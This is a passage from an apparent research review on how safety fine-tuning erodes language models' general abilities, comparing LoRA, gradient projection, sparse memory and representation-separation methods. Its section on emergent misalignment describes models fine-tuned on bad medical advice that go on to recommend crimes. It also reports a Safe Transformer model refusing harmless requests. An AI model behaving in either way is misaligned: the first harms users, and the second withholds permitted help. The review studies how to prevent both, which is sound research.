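However, three subjects are too few to establish a relationship, and the training data also differed in another way. Finance and coding examples teach a model new answers to ordinary requests, while refusals apply to requests that ordinary tests seldom contain. Training on ordinary requests could therefore both raise the similarity and change more of the answers the tests measure. That would still be interference, but it would come from overlap between the training requests and the test questions.

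### LoRA in the OGPSA experiments

Sun, Zhang and colleagues compared LoRA and other methods with gradient projection, and their results are very different. The next table adds LoRA to the earlier averages for full-parameter training, with losses in percentage points.

| Model and training | Average loss, full-parameter | Average loss, LoRA | Safety, full-parameter | Safety, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
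| Qwen, fine-tuning | 3.3 | 4.5 | 85.4 | 88.1 |
| Qwen, DPO | 1.7 | 2.1 | 72.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen, both | 5.1 | 14.1 | 88.4 | 89.2 |
| Llama, fine-tuning | 2.3 | 3.7 | 79.8 | 77.7 |
| Llama, DPO | 9.0 | 2.8 | 72.9 | 71.5 |
| Llama, both | 6.3 | 16.6 | 79.7 | 80.1 |

Models trained with LoRA lost more general ability than those trained with full-parameter training in five of the six comparisons, at similar levels of safety. The worst losses came after both stages of training. Llama's score on IFEval, the test of following instructions, fell from 67.3% to 16.8% with LoRA and to 43.3% with full-parameter training. Qwen's fell from 64.3% to 29.4% with LoRA and to 51.9% with full-parameter training.

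Refusals or invalid answers probably also explain part of this. After both stages with LoRA, Llama scored 10.3% on GPQA, where guessing among the four options would give 25%. Mou and colleagues did not use IFEval, so they could have missed some loss of the same ability in their LoRA models, though those models' scores on a conversation test fell only slightly.

The data differed as well. Sun, Zhang and colleagues used 10,000 harmful prompts with refusals written by GPT-4o-mini, more than twice as many examples as the other study. But the learning rates differ even more, and they line up with which method did better:

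| Study | Full-parameter rate | LoRA rate | Ratio | Which lost less ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun, Zhang and colleagues | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 100 | Full-parameter, in five of six cases |
| Mou and colleagues | 0.000001 | 0.00001 | 10 | LoRA |
| Xue and Mirzasoleiman | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 1 | LoRA, on reasoning models |

Thinking Machines tried many learning rates on ordinary training data and found that the best rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full-parameter training. By that standard, Mou and colleagues made the fairest comparison. The LoRA rate was about ten times too high relative to the full-parameter rate in the OGPSA experiments, and about ten times too low in the reasoning study. But Thinking Machines judged rates by how well models fitted their training data, and the best rate for retaining old abilities could be lower.

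*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) reviews evidence that LoRA is more sensitive to the learning rate than full-parameter training. *Learning Rate Matters*, which retested nine modified forms of LoRA, notes that researchers often show gains over plain LoRA after tuning the training settings only narrowly. No study cited here has tuned both LoRA and full-parameter safety training and compared the resulting models' general ability at equal safety.

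### Orthogonal updates that cause forgetting

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, linked forgetting to orthogonality, which is supposed to prevent it. They compared the main directions of weight matrices before and after training. LoRA often added strong new directions, which they call intruder dimensions, that were nearly orthogonal to all the original ones. Full-parameter training almost never did.

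To test whether intruders cause forgetting, they weakened the strongest one in each matrix of a Llama 2 model trained on mathematics. Cutting it to 30% of its strength removed a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. Weakening original directions of similar strength made forgetting worse.

LoRA still forgot less than full-parameter training after a single task at ordinary learning rates. At high rates it produced more intruder dimensions and could forget more. It also forgot more when Shuttleworth and colleagues trained a small model on six tasks in turn, because each task added its own intruder dimensions. The OGPSA experiments used a high learning rate and two stages of training, so their poor results for LoRA fit this pattern.

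Orthogonality can fail to protect a model because ordinary inputs are not confined to its main directions. If an update adds one new input direction v, with strength θ and output direction u, the layer computes

y = Wx + θ(v · x)u

Most inputs have at least a small component along v, so a large enough θ will disturb them even if v is orthogonal to every main direction of W.

In *The Intruder Threshold*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) used the singular values of the original weights to calculate how strong an update has to be before it creates an intruder. They then scaled up a LoRA update to Mistral 7B in two different sets of layers, keeping the total size of the change equal. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 4.9 to 9,340 when they scaled the layers where the update exceeded the predicted threshold, but only to 39 when they scaled the others. The same comparison on Qwen and Llama showed a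 difference of only about 1.5 times.

They also made artificial updates of equal size. Strong updates in random directions created intruders in every matrix, while updates aligned with the original main directions created none at any strength. Aligned updates could still damage old abilities without creating an intruder.

Halving Mistral's learning rate from 0.0002 to 0.0001 reduced the share of layers above the threshold from 91% to 27%. Perplexity rose by 1.12 instead of 4.71, and the model did slightly better on the mathematics it was learning. Qwen's perplexity rose by only 0.35 over 1,000 steps at the higher rate.

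The Qwen result makes it doubtful that intruder dimensions explain the OGPSA losses. Sun, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen with LoRA at half that rate for about 310 steps, yet its IFEval score fell by 35 points. Learning to refuse may have changed how Qwen answers while hardly affecting its perplexity on Wikipedia.

### Low rank in reasoning models

Mou and colleagues left out reasoning models, where *Safety Tax* had found its large loss. Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested three of them, with 7, 8 and 14 billion weights, using the same DirectRefusal data. Even at rank one, LoRA made the models about as safe as full-parameter training did and kept their scores in mathematics, science and coding close to the originals. They tested the models after every epoch, which makes it less likely that LoRA looked better only because it had learned less.

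The high full-parameter rate still weakens the comparison, because Piskorz and colleagues saw substantial forgetting at the same rate.

*Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* also used LoRA, on only a few layers, to make four reasoning models safer without reducing their reasoning ability. It found that reasoning training had masked the models' earlier safety behaviour without removing it. If so, these models have little left to learn from safety training, and a small update may be enough for that reason alone.

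Xue and Mirzasoleiman offer a theory in which low rank helps even though orthogonality does not. In their linear model, the old ability and the safety task use orthogonal inputs by assumption. Full-parameter training still destroys the old ability, because the safety inputs contain a little noise in every other direction. The best weights for the safety task ignore that noise, so training eventually sets the old weights to zero. LoRA can cancel only as many old directions as it has rank to spare:

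loss of old ability ≤ C × (spare rank / dimension of old ability)

Here C is the loss from erasing the ability completely, and the dimension measures how many directions the ability is spread over. With three spare ranks, an ability spread over about 120 directions loses at most 2.5% of C, while one spread over 15 could lose 20%. The theory assumes that training continues until it can improve no further, and five epochs may not be enough.

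They expected LoRA to protect reasoning better than instruction following, which they think uses fewer directions. In a small chat model, LoRA did fail to balance safety and instruction following well. The IFEval losses in the OGPSA experiments also fit this prediction, but nobody has measured how many directions either ability uses.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman also tested orthogonality directly. By their measures, LoRA updates overlapped with the original weights only slightly less than full-parameter updates did. Penalizing this overlap during training made no significant difference at any strength they tried. They then took a finished update and removed everything along the original weights' 64 main input and output directions. This made the model less safe, so they enlarged the rest of the update to compensate. The resulting balance between safety and ability was slightly better than ordinary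 LoRA's on three tests and slightly worse on a coding test.

If LoRA preserved reasoning mainly because it is orthogonal, removing the remaining overlap should have helped more consistently. The drop in safety also suggests that the refusals depended partly on the model's main directions, so LoRA had not placed safety in a separate subspace.

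## Whether separating representations works better than restricting updates

Gradient projection and LoRA limit how a model's weights can change. The hippocampus instead reduces interference by changing the patterns it stores. Researchers have also tried removing a chosen direction from a network's activations throughout training. Papers describe all of these methods in terms of subspaces and orthogonality, but the methods can have very different effects on the same network.

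### Changing codes, restricting updates and removing directions

In the Linux example, the benign request x_A and the harmful request x_B had representations with a cosine of 0.8.

Pattern separation lowered the cosine from 0.8 to about 0.1 by adding a number encoding whether the request was about software or a person. Gradient projection left the cosine unchanged and altered the correction instead.

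Removing a direction d from activity means subtracting, from every representation, the part that lies along it:

x′ = x − (d · x)d

The effect of removing d depends on what d encodes. If d is the added number, the cosine returns to 0.8. If d is the direction halfway between the original x_A and x_B, which encodes what they have in common, the remainders point in exactly opposite directions. A unit trained to output +1 for x_A would then output −1 for x_B without any safety training. But each representation would keep only a tenth of its squared length, and the unit could no longer use anything the shared direction encoded, such as the fact that both requests are about how to kill something.

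Separated codes also produce separated updates. For a layer whose gradient is error × xᵀ, the dot products obey a simple rule:

overlap of two gradients = overlap of the errors × overlap of the inputs

If the inputs are orthogonal, the updates are too, so no projection is needed. But making the updates orthogonal by projection leaves the inputs as similar as they were.

Gradient projection is only loosely analogous to the hippocampus. Sun and colleagues' method, OGPSA, needs examples of the old abilities and protects only what those examples cover. In the standard models, the dentate gyrus needs no such examples, because sparse firing reduces a new memory's overlap with nearly everything already stored. CA3 can then store the memory with large, rapid changes, whereas OGPSA's guarantee holds only for small steps.

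### Sharpened codes in small networks

French (1991), in *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, set out the method of raising the busiest units and lowering the rest, which he called activation sharpening. On each training pass, it changes the activity of the middle layer as follows:

busiest units: new activity = old + α(1 − old)

other units: new activity = old − α × old

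In the experiments, α was 0.2, so a unit with an activation of 0.6 moves to 0.68 if it is among the most active and to 0.48 if it is not. The algorithm uses the difference between the original and adjusted activations as an error and changes the weights leading into the middle layer, so the network gradually learns to produce the sharper pattern.

French taught 11 associations to a network with eight units in its middle layer, then taught it one more. The network did very badly when he first retested it on one of the old associations, so he counted how many passes it took to relearn it. An ordinary network needed 330 on average, compared with 81 when he sharpened one unit, 53 with two and 175 with three. Sharpening four gave no benefit. The overlap between codes rose and fell in much the same way. These figures measure how quickly the network relearned an association, which is a weaker result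 than remembering it without retraining.

Sharpening two units probably worked best because eight units provide only eight codes when one is active, too few for 11 associations, but 28 when two are active. French suggested sharpening the smallest number of units that gives every item its own code.

The method did not extend to large data sets. In *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks*, a summary of a later workshop, French explains that such localised codes leave too few distinct patterns. His replacement, prototype biasing, used a second network to learn a prototype code for each answer. Training pulled each new code towards its prototype and pushed it away from the previous item's code, by an amount that depended on how much the two answers differed. Safety training needs this kind of separation, which keeps codes close when the answers agree.

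French expected sharpening to make networks worse at generalising to new examples, and compared the extreme case to a look-up table, which forgets nothing but can't generalise. His 1999 review did report worse generalisation. But at the workshop, Stephan Lewandowsky presented simulations in which sharpening reduced interference without harming generalisation. The harm appeared in models that reduced overlap by making each unit respond to a narrower range of inputs. Whether generalisation suffers therefore seems to depend on how a method separates the representations.

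Lewandowsky also reduced interference just by replacing each 0 in the inputs with −1. Two random patterns that are half zeros and half ones have a cosine of about 0.5, because they share many ones by chance. With −1 in place of 0, the average cosine is zero. Another speaker, Phil Hetherington, reported that networks with relevant earlier training gave new items more orthogonal codes than untrained networks did. If language models behave the same way, their long initial training may already provide some separation.

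### Image models with a hippocampus-like part

The model by Jun and colleagues reached about 90% accuracy on Split-MNIST, a task in which a network learns handwritten digits two at a time. Its slow system is an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds images. Its fast memory is a modern Hopfield network, which stores patterns and turns a noisy or incomplete input into one of them, much as CA3 does in theory.

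Jun and colleagues describe the Hopfield network as performing pattern separation, but it stores the autoencoder's own 48-number codes. No stage recodes similar images to make them less alike, as the dentate gyrus would. The network's outputs for the same digit were further apart than the autoencoder's codes, but the network was set to recall individual items, and that alone could spread out the outputs. The distance they used also grows with the length of the codes, unlike a cosine.

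In *HiCL*, Kapoor, Mackey and colleagues (2025) built a layer modelled on the dentate gyrus. It has 1,024 units and sets all but the most active 5% to zero. The network learns a series of image-classification tasks and gives each task its own expert, a subnetwork with its own sparse layer. Each expert keeps a running average of its sparse codes. A new image passes through every sparse layer, and the expert whose code best matches its average classifies the image.

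Kapoor and colleagues tested HiCL on photographs from ten classes, learned two at a time. The table shows accuracy when the network was given the pair of classes an image came from and when it had to choose among all ten.

| Version | Pair known | All ten classes |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 92.7% | 58.0% |
| Without sparse firing | 55.9% | 30.7% |
| Without using sparse codes to choose an expert | 91.8% | 18.4% |
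| Without the final training stage that separates the codes | 91.6% | 19.2% |
| Without the part modelled on CA3 | 92.3% | 58.7% |

The 55.9% score in the second row suggests that removing sparse firing stopped the model from learning properly, rather than bringing forgetting back. Guessing between two classes would score 50%, and plain fine-tuning with no protection scored 66%. Kapoor and colleagues instead take the row as proof that sparse separation is critical.

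A network that could recognize only the latest pair of classes would score at most 20% across all ten, so the versions in the next two rows were choosing the wrong expert. When the researchers supplied the correct pair, accuracy returned to about 92%. The separated codes therefore helped the model select the right expert, while the experts' separate weights helped preserve what it had learned. The model also used replay and a penalty on changing important weights. With 200 stored examples per task, a larger version scored 60.5% on all ten classes. Ordinary replay scored 47.8%, and E2Net, an existing method without a dentate-like layer, scored 67.2%. On a harder set with 200 classes, the larger version scored 25.5% and E2Net scored 15.4%.

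### Sparse memory in a language model

Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, applied a similar idea to a language model with 1.3 billion weights. They replaced one of its ordinary layers with a memory of a million slots, each with a key and a value. For each token, the layer finds the slots whose keys best match the token's current representation, 32 in each of four lookups, and combines their values. Different tokens can therefore use almost entirely different weights in this layer.

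During fine-tuning, the method changes only the values of slots that are specific to the new material. It scores each slot with a formula from document search:

score = share of this batch's lookups × ln((N + 1) / (n + 1))

N is the number of background batches, drawn from ordinary training text, and n is the number of those batches that use the slot. A slot used by every background batch scores zero. A slot that receives 1% of the lookups and is used by 9 of 1,000 background batches scores 0.046. The algorithm updates the 500 highest-scoring slots and freezes everything else.

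Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 facts, one after another, and then tested it on NaturalQuestions, a set of unrelated factual questions. The model lost 89% of its original score after full-parameter fine-tuning, 71% after LoRA and 11% after sparse memory fine-tuning. Sparse memory fine-tuning learned the new facts at least as well as the other two methods.

This comparison is fairer than many comparisons of LoRA and full-parameter safety training, because the researchers tried a range of learning rates and LoRA sizes. However, they used plain gradient descent for the sparse method and AdamW for the other two. When all three used AdamW, the sparse method still caused less forgetting, but by a smaller margin. Plain gradient descent also reduced forgetting with the other two methods, but the models then learned fewer of the new facts.

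When Lin and colleagues updated every slot that a batch used, instead of restricting the updates, the model learned about as much but forgot more. Some slots probably serve grammar or general knowledge, so almost any text relies on them. The method therefore needs restricted updates as well as the sparse code that the model learned in its initial training. It does not separate the codes for new material any further.

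In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) replaced three layers of an already trained model, the half-billion-weight Qwen2.5, with memory layers. This damaged the model, so they had to retrain the new layers on general conversations before teaching it anything else. Sparse updates then caused less forgetting than full-parameter fine-tuning. A scoring rule based on KL divergence did better than the original rule on one set of facts and worse on another.

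Neither study tried safety training, and a refusal has to work for far more requests than a single fact does. The choice of background text would also matter a great deal. When Lin and colleagues used the new facts themselves as the background, the model forgot significantly more, because the scores no longer protected slots that other subjects used. For safety training, the background would need to include harmless requests that sound harmful. Otherwise, the algorithm could change the slots those requests use.

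### Removing a subspace from activity

Emergent misalignment is a broad worsening of a model's behavior after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. A model trained to give bad medical advice may start recommending crimes in answer to unrelated questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, compared changing the model's activity with changing its gradients as ways to prevent this in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

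Before any fine-tuning, Nadaf had the model read identical responses after two prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful. Nadaf used the differences in activity across four subjects to define a small "persona" subspace, then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing this subspace from its activity on every pass. Broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing a random subspace of the same rank at the same layers left the rate at 27.5%. In a separate pair of runs, blocking weight updates along the persona subspace barely changed the rate, which was 26.6% with the restriction and 26.7% without it.

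The subspace partly overlapped with a direction associated with the model's normal role as an assistant. Removing only the part orthogonal to that direction still gave a rate of 0.0%, so the overlap does not explain the result. The random control is weaker, however, because it matched the subspace's size but not how much of the model's activity lay in it. Deleting a subspace with more activity could be more disruptive regardless of what it encoded.

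Besides applying the projection in different places, Nadaf trained seven kinds of weight matrix in the activity experiment and only two in the gradient experiment. Each result can be judged against its own baseline, but comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of where the projection was applied.

Blocking the gradient could fail because updates in earlier layers can still change what the two matrices output along the persona subspace. The matrices add their output to the stream of activity that runs through the model. If W is one of them and ΔW is its update, the projection ensures that ΔW adds nothing along the subspace, but W still does. When updates in earlier layers change the input from x to x′, the output along the subspace changes from that of Wx to that of Wx′.

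The result therefore provides little evidence about methods such as NSPO, which restrict updates on the input side of each matrix. Removing a direction d from activity also restricts updates in this way. A layer's gradient is error × xᵀ, so if its input x has no component along d, neither does its update. Testing an input-side restriction alone would show how much of the effect came from the updates and how much from the missing activity, but Nadaf did not do this.

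Removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning its narrow training task. Nadaf scored how far the model had picked up the bad advice it was trained on. The score fell from 0.902 to zero when the subspace was removed, and to 0.819 with the gradient restriction. It comes from the same alignment ratings as the main result, so the two were bound to move together to some extent. Even so, a method that stops a model from learning its training task would be useless for safety training, where developers want the model to learn new behaviour and keep its old abilities. The remaining answers were coherent, but Nadaf did not test mathematics, coding or knowledge.

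Timing also mattered, since removing the subspace from the activity of a model that had already finished fine-tuning eliminated only 36% of the misalignment. Pushing activity away from the persona direction, rather than deleting that direction, can increase misalignment. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) did this during full-parameter fine-tuning on bad medical advice, and misalignment rose from about 19% to 28% in a model with 32 billion weights and from about 24% to 50% in one with 7 billion. Random directions caused no increase, and the pattern held across three training runs at each size.

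Nadaf reports that Drake and Eberstadt attribute the reversal to compensation. If fitting the bad examples requires a value of 0.5 along the persona direction and the researchers subtract 1 throughout training, the weights learn to produce 1.5. When the subtraction stops, the model is more misaligned than it would have been without the subtraction. Deleting the direction prevents this compensation because the value is zero whatever the weights are.

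### Making one concept orthogonal to the rest

A more direct way to separate codes would be to choose one concept and make every other concept orthogonal to it. Selective orthogonalisation via noise injection (SONI) is a proposal for doing this by adding random noise along the chosen concept's direction during fine-tuning. The noise is strongest for representations that partly resemble the concept or point the opposite way, and zero for those orthogonal to it or identical to it. The noise makes other concepts that overlap with this direction harder for the network to reconstruct, so training rotates them away from it.

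So far the evidence comes from toy networks that compress a list of features into fewer dimensions. In one, five features shared two dimensions and formed a regular pentagon. After fine-tuning, the chosen feature was orthogonal to the others, but two of the five had disappeared. The loss was unavoidable because, in a plane, everything orthogonal to one direction lies on a single line, which has room for only two features pointing in opposite directions.

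Larger networks have more room, and the method also worked with up to 1,600 features. It broke down when inputs contained more than about one active feature on average, because the noise then kept disturbing the chosen feature's neighbours. This is a serious obstacle for language models, since a sentence usually involves many concepts at once. Its developers have not tried the method on a language model or measured its effect on safety.

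### Separation and the alignment tax

Some safety studies have separated representations or modules and then measured general ability. Lu and colleagues came closest to pattern separation by moving the representations of harmful prompts away from those of similar but harmless prompts before teaching refusals. Over-refusal fell sharply, but one model lost accuracy on tests of knowledge and science.

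Feng, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Transformer*, went further by inserting a narrow channel into the middle of a one-billion-weight Llama model, with one bit recording whether a request is safe and several others for content. They trained the later layers on pairs in which the same harmless prompt had a helpful answer when the safety bit was 1 and a refusal when it was 0.

The model then refused 99.5% of the harmful requests in XSTest, up from 42%. But it answered only 33% of the harmless ones, down from 95%, and refused a question about killing a Python process. Setting the bit to 1 by hand brought compliance back to 95%. The bit had separated the decision to refuse from the ability to answer, but the classifier that set it still misclassified harmless requests that resembled harmful ones.

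General ability fell even with the bit set to 1. Scores dropped from 36.1% to 24.0% on GSM8K and from 46.2% to 41.7% on MMLU. Fine-tuning on the same helpful answers without the channel lowered them only to 33.6% and 45.6%, so most of the loss came from the new design or from learning to refuse on command. Feng and colleagues suspect that the narrow channel discards information the model needs for step-by-step reasoning.

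In *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (2025), Krishna, Cheng and colleagues left the original model unchanged and put safety in separate modules. If one module classifies a request as safe, the original model answers alone. Otherwise, a second module, trained with DPO to give safe responses, takes over. They tried two designs for the second module: a trained copy of the model's last two layers, and a small network running alongside the model. They compared both with LoRA on Zephyr-7B, a chat model with no earlier safety training.

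| Model | MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10) | MMLU | StrongREJECT (lower is safer) | JailbreakBench (higher is safer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 7.07 | 51.20 | 0.58 | 15 |
| LoRA | 6.37 | 45.99 | 0.04 | 66 |
| Classifier and copied layers | 7.07 | 50.15 | 0.11 | 55 |
| Classifier and side network | 6.89 | 48.69 | 0.04 | 74 |

The side network was at least as safe as LoRA and lost about half as much on MMLU, but most of the benefit seems to come from the classifier. Without it, the copied layers kept 92% of the original MT-Bench score and LoRA kept 90%, so storing the safety weights separately made little difference. Letting the same classifier switch the LoRA update on and off would be a useful control. The small remaining losses on MMLU must come largely from questions the classifier flagged as unsafe, since the original model answers all the others.

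These studies separate harmful requests from harmless ones, or safety weights from general ones. No published study appears to have separated the representations used in safety training from those used for mathematics or coding and measured whether the alignment tax fell. Li and colleagues describe their SafeSteer method as segregating safety from general ability, because a two-dimensional plot of 300 general prompts looked almost the same before and after training. The plot shows that the method barely changed general representations, but not that the representations of harmful requests became more distinct from them.

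Full separation would also make harm harder to recognise, because recognising it takes general knowledge. Krishna and colleagues compared small classifiers that had access to the main model's representations with classifiers that used equally little compute but had no access. They scored each classifier by the probability that it ranked a randomly chosen unsafe item above a randomly chosen safe one. For Qwen2.5-7B, access to the representations raised this score from 0.92 to 0.98 for hate speech and from 0.90 to 0.93 for unsafe requests. For spotting false statements in summaries, which requires more understanding, the score rose from 0.61 to 0.88, as high as that of a separate classifier with seven billion weights.

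A safety module can therefore benefit from general representations without changing them, which avoids interference with the original model. But the original model then can't benefit from what the module learns. In *Addition by Subtraction*, safety fine-tuning also raised scores on TruthfulQA. A module that acts only on requests flagged as dangerous could not produce a similar gain on ordinary questions.
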